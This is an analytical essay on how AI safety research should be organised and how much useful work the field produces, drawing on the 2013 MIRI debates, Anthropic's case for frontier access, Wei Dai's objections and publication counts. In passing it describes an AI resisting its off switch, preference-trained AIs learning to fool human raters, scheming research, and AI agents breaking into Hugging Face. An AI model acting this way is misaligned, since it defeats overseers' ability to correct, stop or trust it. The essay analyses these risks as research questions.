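A benchmark helps only if a better score means more safety, which is what MIRI doubted most. Muehlhauser told Steinhardt he had learned from the research workshops that someone who treats a question as an interesting logic puzzle can work all day on material very close to what MIRI cares about and produce nothing of discernible value to it. He said the people who had contributed by far the most had asked how an AI would use the result. Years later, a commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* similarly wrote that alignment "probably requires really focused attention" and that research done for other purposes probably wouldn't help with some of its core problems.

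The long discussion of the off switch at the 2013 meeting is a good example of what they were worried about. Yudkowsky wanted a description of an AI that can rewrite itself and still has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt treated this as a question about programs and suggested a machine that reads a number every thousand steps or so and halts if the number is ever a one. Yudkowsky said this missed the point, because an AI that wants to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks can't build as high once it has shut down. If it sees a hand reaching for the switch, it will block it, even if it would halt once somebody pressed the switch. Steinhardt was an able researcher who took the subject seriously, but he still began by solving a different and much easier problem.

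But once Steinhardt understood the problem, he gave a good reason not to start with it. He thought the hard version depended on several other problems, such as how to describe an AI that is part of the world it reasons about, so he would first work on the difficulty with the fewest prerequisites. Yudkowsky called this approach reasonable and said it was how he had arrived at the switch problem. Steinhardt's misunderstanding was cleared up in less than an hour of conversation, so it is a weak argument against recruiting newcomers, though it suggests that a field needs people who will have such conversations with them.

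Yudkowsky and Steinhardt also disagreed about how useful other fields would probably be. Steinhardt said there were entire academic fields MIRI didn't engage with, and that each probably contained at least one good idea. Yudkowsky replied that it was hard enough to do useful work on Friendly AI on purpose, let alone by accident. Shah was again more optimistic, and thought the machine learning community would solve the problems it met rather than patch them in ways that would fail in more capable systems. He called this a likely crux and admitted he didn't know why other people's intuitions differed from his.

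In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, Christiano accepted that many alignment projects don't address the key difficulties, partly because researchers drift toward whatever is tractable. But he thought Yudkowsky confused two claims: that people have to align a dangerously powerful AI correctly on the first attempt, which may be true, and that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures with weaker systems before then, which doesn't follow. A thousand researchers can run far more experiments than ten, but most of that advantage disappears if they can't learn from those experiments.

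Yudkowsky had also written that nobody else could have produced the list of dangers in *AGI Ruin*, and that this showed how little other people were likely to contribute. Christiano disagreed. He thought the document was mostly rhetoric or teaching, and that its choice of important ideas reflected Yudkowsky's own interests. He thought other researchers hadn't written it because they had other priorities. This is the circularity objection again, made by the one person Yudkowsky had named as being at his level.

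### Whether open research would speed up AI

Yudkowsky objected that a public field would teach the world to build AGI before it learned to build a safe one, and his objection extended beyond safety research. Amodei said he had several times heard Yudkowsky suggest that efforts to make science more honest, which Amodei and Steinhardt supported, might be harmful because they would speed up AI more than Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said it was harder to make this argument about scientific honesty in particular, but that he felt ambivalent when he read news of academic growth.

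Karnofsky replied that people can agree to hold back, and that in the past they had sometimes recognized a technology as dangerous and agreed not to do certain things with it until everyone was ready, often with the government taking control. He wanted someone to study these cases properly. He also hoped to persuade AI researchers simultaneously that the danger was real, that they should be careful, and that they should work on it. A field worried about its own results might keep some of them private. But this would require thousands of people to keep secrets, which Yudkowsky wasn't sure even a well-guarded team could do.

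Hendrycks and Woodside gave a more modest answer. They asked researchers to choose work that improves safety without making AI generally more capable. The advice is sensible but hard to follow. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by asking people which of two short clips of behavior they preferred and rewarding the systems accordingly. They meant it as safety research, because it let people convey goals that they couldn't write down. OpenAI later used the technique to train ChatGPT, whose success set off a race among AI companies. This is a strong example for Yudkowsky's argument, although a company that wanted a helpful chatbot would probably have found some such method anyway.

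### What happened after 2013

The field that Karnofsky wanted began to form almost at once. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records an open letter on AI, a conference in Puerto Rico and the founding of OpenAI in 2015. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley. This was years before most people thought AGI was close, so Karnofsky was right that the field didn't need a watershed to get started. Not everyone welcomed the field. In *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) recalled watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer and hearing researchers repeatedly insist that the talks should cover only short-term issues.

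The watershed Amodei had suggested came after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of academics, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test frontier models.

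In 2013, Yudkowsky ranked dangers by how easy they are to understand, from asteroids through global warming, engineered viruses and nanotechnology to Friendly AI. He thought governments could understand them only as far as engineered viruses. He also doubted that a letter like the one Einstein sent President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb would still work. Karnofsky strongly disagreed, and said it wasn't that hard to get powerful people to back you once you told them a technology had military implications. Karnofsky was closer to the truth about whether governments would listen. That doesn't show they understood the problem, since a government can test models for dangerous abilities without having any view on how to align a superintelligence.

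But AI companies became much more important to the field than Karnofsky expected. He had imagined something like string theory, with academics in the lead. Company researchers have motives that he didn't discuss in 2013, such as the need to make a product behave as intended. This fits his claim that cause neutrality isn't necessary, but it also means the companies decide which problems get the most attention.

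This affected research on how an AI should acquire its values. Yudkowsky forecast that the question would be neglected for thirty years, but the work on human preferences appeared within four. He also expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction. He thought that before the end of the world it might produce a program that watches someone rename a few variables and offers to rename the rest, a level that language models passed long ago.

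He could still say that the companies had solved the wrong problem, and he had explained why at the meeting. An AI that learns to predict what people will approve of also learns all the ways to fool them, because those also win approval. Training on human preferences has this weakness because it rewards an AI for approval. Steinhardt had answered that a capable AI would distinguish people who agree after careful thought from people it has manipulated. That is plausible, but the AI also has to care about the difference, and Steinhardt agreed that nothing in its knowledge of the world would make it care.

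No one took up the other nine-tenths of Yudkowsky's plan either, which was to build the whole AI to an unusually rigorous standard. Muehlhauser had guessed that the easiest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms," and the companies have taken something like that route. So the world mobilized, as Shulman expected, but mostly to make such systems safer rather than to build the design MIRI had in mind.

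Shulman's claim that a mobilized community could finish in a fraction of the time is still unproven. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was ten years old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Two months later Amodei, the paper's first author, was asking for another year or two. Such incidents are at least the kind of gradual warning that Yudkowsky hadn't expected but said would make him more hopeful.

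## Two other views: access matters more than size, or neither kind of effort is enough

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky argued about who should work on AI safety and how many people it would take. They said little about equipment, which didn't matter much at the time. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, less than a decade ago an academic could train a language model on a handful of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, but a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of them, hundreds of millions of dollars and a team of expensive engineers. If the most useful safety research needs such models, a small team with access to one might make more progress than a large field without it.

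### The argument from access

Anthropic gives this as a major reason for its existence. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the belief that scientists rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study. Researchers who rely on theory alone may spend years on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. The document then gives four reasons why smaller models won't do:

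- Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Another is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles.
- Researchers have to see how methods and models change with size, because the models they worry about are future ones.
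- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to produce convincing evidence of it.

In the earlier inequality, exclusive access raises *a* (the team's output per person) and keeps *s* (the relevant share) low. If only 5 percent of what the 500 outsiders learn from small models holds for frontier models, the team of 10 is ahead, just as it was when the outsiders were working on the wrong problem. But this time the disadvantage is easy to fix, because on the access view the outsiders would overtake the team as soon as somebody gave them the models. So the argument favors a small team only while companies restrict access.

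The team is also larger than it looks, since it depends on everyone who designs, trains and pays for the model. *The Checklist*, a planning essay from inside Anthropic, says that the company's safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology." It warns that Anthropic could fall behind if it ran short of computing power, botched a major training run or missed a shift in how people build AI. A fair estimate of the cost of a safety result would include some of what the company spends to stay at the frontier.

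Access has probably become more valuable since 2023. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei compared studying alignment risks in models from that time to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight." These remarks support the first of Anthropic's four reasons, but they weaken the claim that safety researchers already needed frontier models in 2023. If even the best models then could teach researchers so little about alignment risks, someone with a slightly worse model wasn't missing much about them. Anthropic could reply that it had to be at the frontier then to be there now.

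None of the four reasons requires a company to be in first place, since a model a few months behind the leader would usually work as well. Yet Anthropic said in 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place," according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic also has a reason besides research to build frontier models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a "race to the top," in which a careful, successful company gets its rivals to compete on safety. But Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei admits a company can do this from second place too.

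### What companies do to the research

One objection is that a company with something to sell will influence what its researchers find and publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right, and that this affected which projects people took on, because nobody wants to spend months on work the company may not let them publish. Another former OpenAI researcher said claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Such pressure reduces a team's useful output by an amount outsiders can't measure, because they never see the projects that weren't started. Some company employees also say they have little more access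 to the models than academics do.

Independent nonprofits avoid the sales pressure, but they still belong to the small social world around the companies. Their staff often come from the companies, have friends there and depend on the same few donors. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024, and it is also Transformer's main funder. In a group this close, one company's preferences can set the direction for everyone. Dan Hendrycks called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, "misguided," and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind later scaled back some of its own interpretability work. Hendrycks may be wrong about interpretability, but people with excellent access evidently disagree about how to use that access.

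Other researchers compared the study of scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its overseers, to the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They took the risk seriously but objected that a small, overlapping group of authors, who already expected dangerous AI, would tend to read too much into strange behavior.

Skeptics could normally repeat the experiments, but they can't do so on a model they aren't allowed to use. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei conceded, as Ball quotes him, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Amodei proposes giving teams of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each frontier company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This access would help a lot with checking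 the companies' claims. But the evaluators' job is to verify that a company keeps its commitments and to help assess its models, and a research field also needs people who can pursue their own questions.

A company at the frontier also has trouble stopping, and Shulman saw the ability to stop as one of the main advantages of a small team. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. One of Calvin's criticisms is that the third version of its policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had set the company back in some way, including a delay to its model Mythos. Both Calvin's criticisms and Amodei's examples seem fair. But a company that stops for long falls behind, and then loses the access it was building the models to get.

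### Knowing that an answer is right

Frontier models help with questions that an experiment can answer. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has argued since 2013 that experiments can't answer some of the most important questions in AI safety.

Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* responded to Shulman, who expected an ideal Friendly AI team to adopt very high standards of proof, recognize its limits and biases, and stop if its design fell short. Dai asked how a team could ever meet those standards. A Friendly AI design makes many philosophical assumptions, explicitly or not, and a powerful enough AI might fix them forever. Yet philosophers have fully solved almost none of their significant problems. If a careful team would predictably have to give up, Dai didn't see the point of aiming for that outcome.

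A commenter objected that this is a selection effect, because people stop calling a problem philosophy once they have solved it. Dai answered that those problems were generally ones where people could check a proposed answer with a proof or an experiment. He didn't think the problems in Friendly AI were of that kind.

Yudkowsky expected the answers to hard philosophical problems to fit on a page once somebody had cleared up the confusion. Dai replied that a short answer can still be hard to find. In computer science, for example, the question of whether P equals NP has a yes-or-no answer that nobody knows. It asks roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians would at least recognize a proof if they had one. In philosophy, Dai thought, people can only gain confidence slowly, by trying and failing to find holes in an idea or a better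 alternative to it.

He therefore worried that Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong and think they were right, rather than fail and waste his donors' money. The people who came up with utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction (a mathematical theory of ideal prediction) all missed problems that others found later. The inequality leaves out this disadvantage of small teams because it includes only how much each side produces. One gifted person can come up with an answer, but finding the mistake in it may take someone who thinks differently. Dai once asked Yudkowsky how the rest of a team would catch his errors if he were its only philosopher.

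Philosophers' failure to agree on free will didn't trouble Yudkowsky, because they thought and worked so differently from him. He said he would be more nervous about another problem he planned to tackle if Gary Drescher had spent decades on it, since Drescher had solved free will the same way Yudkowsky had. Dai asked whether Yudkowsky would become less confident if Drescher disagreed with him on several points. This was a good question because someone who takes only like-minded people seriously will hear few objections.

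Paul Christiano doubted that a safe AI needed such answers at all. He suggested that developers might build an AI that does what people would have wanted if they had thought longer, or one that leaves people in control to decide later. He asked for one hard philosophical problem that people had to solve before human-level AI arrived. Dai said he couldn't name one, because each design raises its own problems, such as how to define "thought longer." Christiano added that there are usually many ways to do something, and that they are unlikely to all need the same impossible step. He needed only one design that avoids such problems, but no finished design existed for him to cite, and Dai hadn't shown that every design runs into one.

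### Why a large open effort might not help

Dai thought a large academic field would almost certainly be unsafe, even though he also thought philosophy needs many critics. This was because people who care mostly about the near future, or who think their values are simple and easy to give to an AI, would use the field's results before the safety work was complete.

Dai explained the mechanism to Christiano in the discussion under *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*. AI improves in spurts, often with a new kind of design, and it is hard to do safety work for a design before it exists. After each spurt, careful groups have to stop and do that work while the others go ahead. Because AIs are easy to copy, even a short delay could leave most of the world's new wealth with uncontrolled systems or systems with simple values. He thought that only a "singleton," a single authority able to block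 a technology everywhere, could prevent this.

Christiano tried to make the disagreement precise with a ratio. He would tentatively welcome anything that sped up the start of serious safety work twice as much as it sped up AI, and at ten times as much he would call it a clear win. He took Dai to be saying that no ratio was good enough. That position makes sense if safety is very far behind. Suppose AI is 30 years away and a safe design is 100 years away, and a new field brings AI forward by one year and the design by ten. The design still arrives 61 years after AI, and the world has one year less before AI arrives. If the design was only 35 years away, it now arrives four years before AI.

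### Dai's later case against the race

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (3 December 2025), Dai argued that MIRI's plan of around 2013 was bad even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy. He said that it relied on new and controversial philosophy, and that a small team would have missed hidden safety problems. It would have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world, which most of the world wouldn't have trusted them with. He also thought the plan had predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. If so, MIRI's net effect could be negative however good its research was. His evidence that the plan inspired others was that Yudkowsky had given a talk that introduced a future founder of DeepMind to AGI, and had later introduced him to an investor. But as one commenter pointed out, Yudkowsky could have done both without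 any plan to build an AI.

The newest part of the argument concerns what Dai calls illegible problems. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* defines a safety problem as legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, so that they probably won't release an AI while it remains unsolved. They may release one despite an illegible problem, because they don't see it. Solving a legible problem can therefore remove the only thing stopping a company from releasing its AI. Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, yet he felt bad when he heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. He realized that he actually wanted people to work on the problems that companies don't yet see.

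A small team, in his view, could never be confident enough that it had found them all. A careful team would therefore never launch its AI, which made the plan pointless, and launching anyway would be reckless. When a commenter imagined a team that had checked everything three or four times, Dai brought up cryptography. Some cryptographic systems had published security proofs that the whole research community could examine, but turned out years later to be insecure because a proof had made a wrong assumption about what an attacker could do. Cryptography is also simpler and much better understood than AI safety. Dai would have been more comfortable if thousands of world-class researchers had examined a design over years or decades, but a team that needed speed and secrecy couldn't allow that. The commenter replied that an expert can still know a system is secure against certain kinds of attack,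 which is true but doesn't help with an attack nobody has thought of.

Another commenter argued that listing the plan's faults proves little unless one compares it with an alternative, because any project to build superintelligence, even a large international one, would probably have the same faults. Dai proposes the same alternative he did twelve years earlier, which is to pause or slow down AI. Amodei now wants to slow down too, but if philosophy progresses as slowly as Dai believes, an extra year or two wouldn't be nearly enough.

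Shulman's prediction has had one partial test. MIRI worked in secret for several years, decided that its approach wouldn't succeed, and changed course, which a third commenter took as the prediction coming true. The test is only partial because giving up research that isn't working is much easier than giving up a design that seems to work, perhaps with rivals close behind, as Shulman's team would have to do. Dai thought it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas had fallen far short instead of almost working.

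### Evidence for and against each view

Good results from company teams wouldn't show that access is the deciding factor, because companies also hire very able people. A better test would be to give outsiders the same access and see whether their output catches up. Embedded evaluators could provide some of this evidence if companies let them do their own research. It would also help to know how often findings from small models hold in large ones, and how much a team loses by working a year behind the leader. If it loses little, universities with older models could do much of the research.

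If Dai is right, open groups of critics should keep finding serious flaws in designs that careful teams have approved. Researchers could test this on a small scale by planting false assumptions in a design and comparing how many a closed team and a large open group each find. It would count against him if people who started from opposed philosophical positions agreed on an answer within a few years, or if a design like the one Christiano had in mind survived long public attack. A lack of known flaws in a deployed system is much weaker evidence against him. Anthropic warned that if safety is essentially unsolvable, this might not become clear until very powerful AI exists.

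## How much useful safety research the rest of the world does

Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Dai argued about how much useful work the rest of the world does, mostly without counting it. Counting researchers and papers is tedious but possible. Judging how much of their work is useful is much harder, and the answer depends heavily on how one measures usefulness.

### Five measures of output

The easiest way to measure useful safety research is to count a team's papers and their citations. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, does this for the whole field. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the average safety article has 28 citations and the average AI article has 16, so other researchers evidently use safety research.

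ETO's *AI safety*, a set of tables for 2019 to 2024, lists the ten companies with the most safety articles. The list includes Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Few people who worry about advanced AI would call Bosch a bigger contributor than Anthropic. Part of the explanation is that ETO defines safety very broadly, so it presumably counts research on whether the software in a car will work. Another reason is probably that AI companies publish much of their research on their own websites. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that ETO also tries to exclude research agendas, so a paper like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably not be counted, even though its purpose was to get other people to do safety research.

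Experts who read the papers can correct for some of this, because they can tell an important result from a minor variation on an old one. That is why Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to grade MIRI's work in 2016. But choosing the experts is difficult. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, governance research and tests of models' outward behavior. They didn't agree on what mistakes the field had made, but a common complaint was that it relied too much on theoretical argument. Many of them criticized MIRI, and nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. A panel like this and a panel from MIRI would probably have given each other's work low marks. Hiding the authors' names from the graders prevents favoritism, but it doesn't help when the graders disagree about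 what the problem is.

A company that builds a safety method into its products has spent money on it, which is better evidence of the method's value than praise. Adoption also shows that a method works outside the laboratory. But companies mostly adopt what helps them sell something. Training on human preferences, for example, spread largely because it made chatbots more useful. Companies can also ignore good work. According to *Best practices already exist*, the researcher Buck Shlegeris has "a list of 40 things, none of which seem that hard," that would help enormously but that companies have no appetite for. If he is right, judging research by adoption gives no credit for working out those 40 things. Research can also be useful without being built into a product. The same post calls a paper on misbehaving AI agents essential because its author used it in most presentations to policymakers.

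A fixed test seems fairer, because every team faces the same problem and nobody's opinion affects the score. Safety researchers rely heavily on such scores. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found automated metrics in 94 percent of the safety papers at ten leading AI conferences. But a method can score well without doing what it is for. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, are meant to break the activity inside a neural network into parts a person can read. For *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), researchers applied the tool to networks with random settings, which had learned nothing, and the usual quality scores were about the same as for trained networks. A good score therefore doesn't show that the tool has found anything the network learned.

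None of these four measures gives a team's counterfactual contribution, which depends on how long the world would have waited for the same result from someone else. The closest thing to a direct measurement is the time until another group finds the same result. If that happens a month later, the team has saved everyone about a month, however clever the result was. But people usually stop looking for a result once it is public, so the delay is visible mainly when two groups finish at almost the same time, and those cases make every team look replaceable. A result that nobody else finds for ten years is just as hard to interpret, because it may have been far ahead of its time, or nobody else may have wanted it.

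### Two papers in nineteen days

Sparse autoencoders are also a good case for trying out the measure of delay, because two groups published them within weeks of each other in autumn 2023.

Both groups wanted to know what the numbers inside a language model mean. Looking at single neurons doesn't help much, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a pattern across many neurons for each concept.

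A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those patterns. It is a second, much simpler network that takes the activity of the first, say a list of 512 numbers, and rebuilds it as a sum of patterns from a longer dictionary that it learns along the way. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

(error in the rebuilt activity) + *α* × (sum of the strengths of the patterns used)

The error term trains the dictionary to reproduce the network's activity. The other term penalizes the use of patterns, so that only a few are active at once. A larger *α* gives fewer active patterns and a less accurate copy. If the method works, each pattern stands for something a person can name. For example, one pattern responded only to apostrophes.

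In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on two small open models. The patterns the autoencoders found scored as easier to interpret on an automated test than those from older methods, although the advantage nearly disappeared in the last layers. In sentences where one person gives something to another, the researchers could change the model's prediction of who receives it by editing fewer patterns than an older method required.

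Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper on 15 September 2023. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) 19 days later, on 4 October. The Anthropic team used a simpler, one-layer model but trained its autoencoders on 8 billion data points and built dictionaries of up to 131,072 patterns. The team had also spent some time looking for a single number to measure whether an autoencoder was working, but hadn't found a satisfactory one.

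Each group wrote one paper, but the Cunningham paper had 5 authors and Anthropic's had 24. Counting papers per author makes the outsiders look almost five times as productive, which is unfair to Anthropic because its paper is a much more detailed study. Counting only conference papers would be even less fair, because the Cunningham paper appeared at a major conference in 2024, while Anthropic put its paper on its own website. Neither group used a frontier model, so better access to such models didn't decide this comparison.

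Neither paper seems to have made the basic result arrive much sooner. Without Cunningham and colleagues' paper, the world would have waited 19 more days for it, and without Anthropic's, the world would have had it just as soon. A team would need about 20 results that each arrive 19 days early to do as much good as one equally valuable result that arrives a year early.

The groups hadn't worked independently, so that conclusion doesn't follow. In 2022 Anthropic published results suggesting that superposition was real, which led three researchers at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, to look for a way to undo it. In their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they tested their method on artificial data where they already knew the right answer. They also thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for his comments. According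 to *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a post by people who reproduced part of the work, Bricken had reproduced it too, and the method struggled on real models at first. Lee Sharkey, one of the three Conjecture researchers, then became an author of the Cunningham paper.

So the 19 days measure only the last step of work that both sides had contributed to. If Anthropic hadn't published its earlier results, the Cunningham paper might have come years later. Conjecture's report may have saved Anthropic time as well, though Bricken and colleagues describe the outside work as an independent investigation. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that other researchers had applied a similar technique to a language model in 2021, and if that counts as the same result, both groups reached it two years after it was first found.

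### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025). He estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from his 2022 estimates of 300 and 100. His technical list has 604 people at 67 active organizations, an average of nine each, so the rest of the world is itself largely a collection of small teams.

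McAleese made what he called an intuitive guess after looking at each organization's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and output. He admitted that he had missed some organizations after readers of another copy of the analysis named several he hadn't known about.

McAleese's numbers for the AI companies surprised some readers. He listed 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. One reader thought Google DeepMind's team was already above 40. Anthropic's figure also looks low, since the sparse autoencoder paper alone had 24 authors two years earlier. Some of those authors surely spent most of their time on other things, and McAleese only included teams that work on safety full-time. He acknowledged that many people who work on safety occasionally could add up to a lot of work.

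Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years went up each time he revised them, and inferred that he was probably missing a third to a half of the field, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese answered that part of the revision came from a simpler rule, which gives each organization its present size in every year since it began. His figures therefore include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. This doesn't affect the total for 2025, but it makes the early totals too high, so his estimate of 21 percent annual growth is probably too low. Even at that rate, the 604 would have grown to about 730 by September 2026.

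The career advice organization 80,000 Hours has a much larger estimate. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*, it thinks "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at universities and the big companies. That category is broader than technical safety, but it may better reflect who could contribute. All these counts leave out AI systems that do research.

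Governments employ few of these people. McAleese put the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff at 50, the most of any organization on his technical list, ahead of Anthropic. He put its governance staff at 25. He also listed 50 people at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, all under governance. The British institute also funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, a grant program that began in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. These researchers, most of whom work at universities or nonprofits, aren't counted in the institute's staff.

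Philanthropists gave $110 million to $130 million to AI safety in 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*. The figure is secondhand, but it roughly fits the $205 million Coefficient Giving has given since January 2024. A year's giving could pay 600 researchers about $200,000 each, though companies and governments already pay many of them. Philanthropic figures exclude companies' spending on safety, including the computing power for experiments, which may well cost more than the researchers do.

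### How many papers they write

ETO found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. The number published each year quadrupled over that period, but the rest of AI research grew as well. ETO includes any research that helps AI systems work in real use with few harmful side effects, so work on biased algorithms and on the reliability of image recognition can qualify. A classifier picked out the articles, sometimes wrongly. The count covers only articles with English titles and abstracts, and it excludes research that companies don't publish.

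That is 7,500 articles a year. The 600 people in McAleese's count would each have to write more than twelve a year to reach that total, so most of the authors must be people he left out, and the two sources cover very different fields.

Silva defined safety research more narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences and classified 2,182 of them as safety research. The number rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. A second language model's classifications nearly always matched the first's on which papers to consider. They matched less closely on whether safety was central to those papers, and much of that agreement could have been chance.

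*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI risks that researchers overlook, uses a broader definition of safety research for a similar set of conferences. It counts more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12 percent of the total. The definition affects the trend even more than the level. On the broad count, safety's share rose steadily from 9 percent in 2022 to 12 percent in 2025, while on Silva's narrower count it more than quadrupled, from 1.5 percent in 2023 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The choice of definition can therefore make researchers' attention to safety look either recent or longstanding.

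The leading companies account for few of these papers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney (2024) searched for all the relevant research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. He found 80 papers, fewer than three a month for the three companies combined. He sorted them into nine approaches and named two more that only universities and civil society had explored. Companies had published little or nothing in three areas, and he didn't expect their incentives to work on these areas to improve much. Outsiders may be the only people working on those problems, which is a reason to value their work more than its quantity suggests.

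Even a perfect count of publications might not show how seriously a company takes safety. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* measured safety's share of what companies publish, and warned at the top that this number had a dubious connection to what really mattered.

### Which work counts

The relevant share affects the answer more than any of these counting problems. Suppose we compare a team of 10, all of whose work is relevant, with 600 outside researchers. The table shows how productive each team member must be, relative to an outsider whose work is relevant, for the team's total output to equal everyone else's. The last column uses 3,000 outsiders, one interpretation of "several thousand."

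| Relevant share | Outsiders whose work counts, out of 600 | Productivity each member needs | Productivity needed against 3,000 outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 | 60 times | 300 times |
| 10% | 60 | 6 times | 30 times |
| 1% | 6 | 0.6 times | 3 times |

If all outside safety researchers work on the right problem, the team almost certainly produces less than they do. If 10 percent do, each team member has to match six of them to keep up, which is hard but not absurd. If only 1 percent do, the team produces more even if its members are somewhat worse than those researchers. McAleese may have undercounted the outside researchers, but this matters much less than whether the share is 1 percent or 10, because doubling the headcount only doubles the output each member needs, while going from 1 percent to 10 multiplies it by ten.

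The calculation is generous to the team because it assumes that none of the team's work is wasted. If only a tenth of that work is relevant, every requirement in the table is ten times higher. If the team's work is relevant only as often as other people's, the requirement returns to 60 times, whatever the share is. Yudkowsky's side therefore has to show both that most safety research is useless and that the team's research is useful much more often.

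A share of 100 percent makes sense for people who define safety roughly as ETO does, as making sure that AI systems work properly and don't hurt anyone. By that definition, a paper on biased hiring software counts as safety research as much as one on superintelligence does. People who worry mainly about extreme risks can also defend a high share if they agree with Hendrycks and Woodside that nobody can say in advance which approaches will matter. Exactly 100 percent is too high, since every field produces work that leads nowhere, but some of the team's work will lead nowhere too, so 60 times is still about the right requirement.

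Someone who counted only the papers in Silva's figures that deal most directly with dangerous AI would get close to ten percent. The largest of these topics, with 113 papers, is scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, has 37. With the papers on monitoring, scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, controlling untrusted models, and models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, the total is 199 of 2,182, or 9 percent. Christiano might defend a figure like this, since he agrees that many alignment projects avoid the key difficulties but doesn't think the whole field does.

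This estimate depends heavily on whether interpretability is included. Including its 761 papers raises the share from 9 to 44 percent. The specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* were enthusiastic about mechanistic interpretability and Hendrycks wasn't, so their estimates would differ by a factor of almost five from this topic alone.

People who agree that about 10 percent of safety research is useful may have almost entirely different papers in mind. Silva argues that AI safety can't succeed while it ignores harm to Black people, and found that only 246 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 11 percent, mention any harm to people or social groups. Yudkowsky's supporters would probably reject many of those 246 papers and keep much of the research Silva objects to.

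Judging by *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky would be the obvious person to defend an estimate that 1 percent or less of this research is useful, and the field's growth from 300 researchers to 600 wouldn't have changed his mind. Someone who thinks that only agent foundations, MIRI's old specialty, deals with the real problem would get a similar figure from McAleese's list, which has three active organizations in that category with eight people between them. A team of ten doing the same work would outnumber them, though the list leaves out academics who work on such questions under another name.

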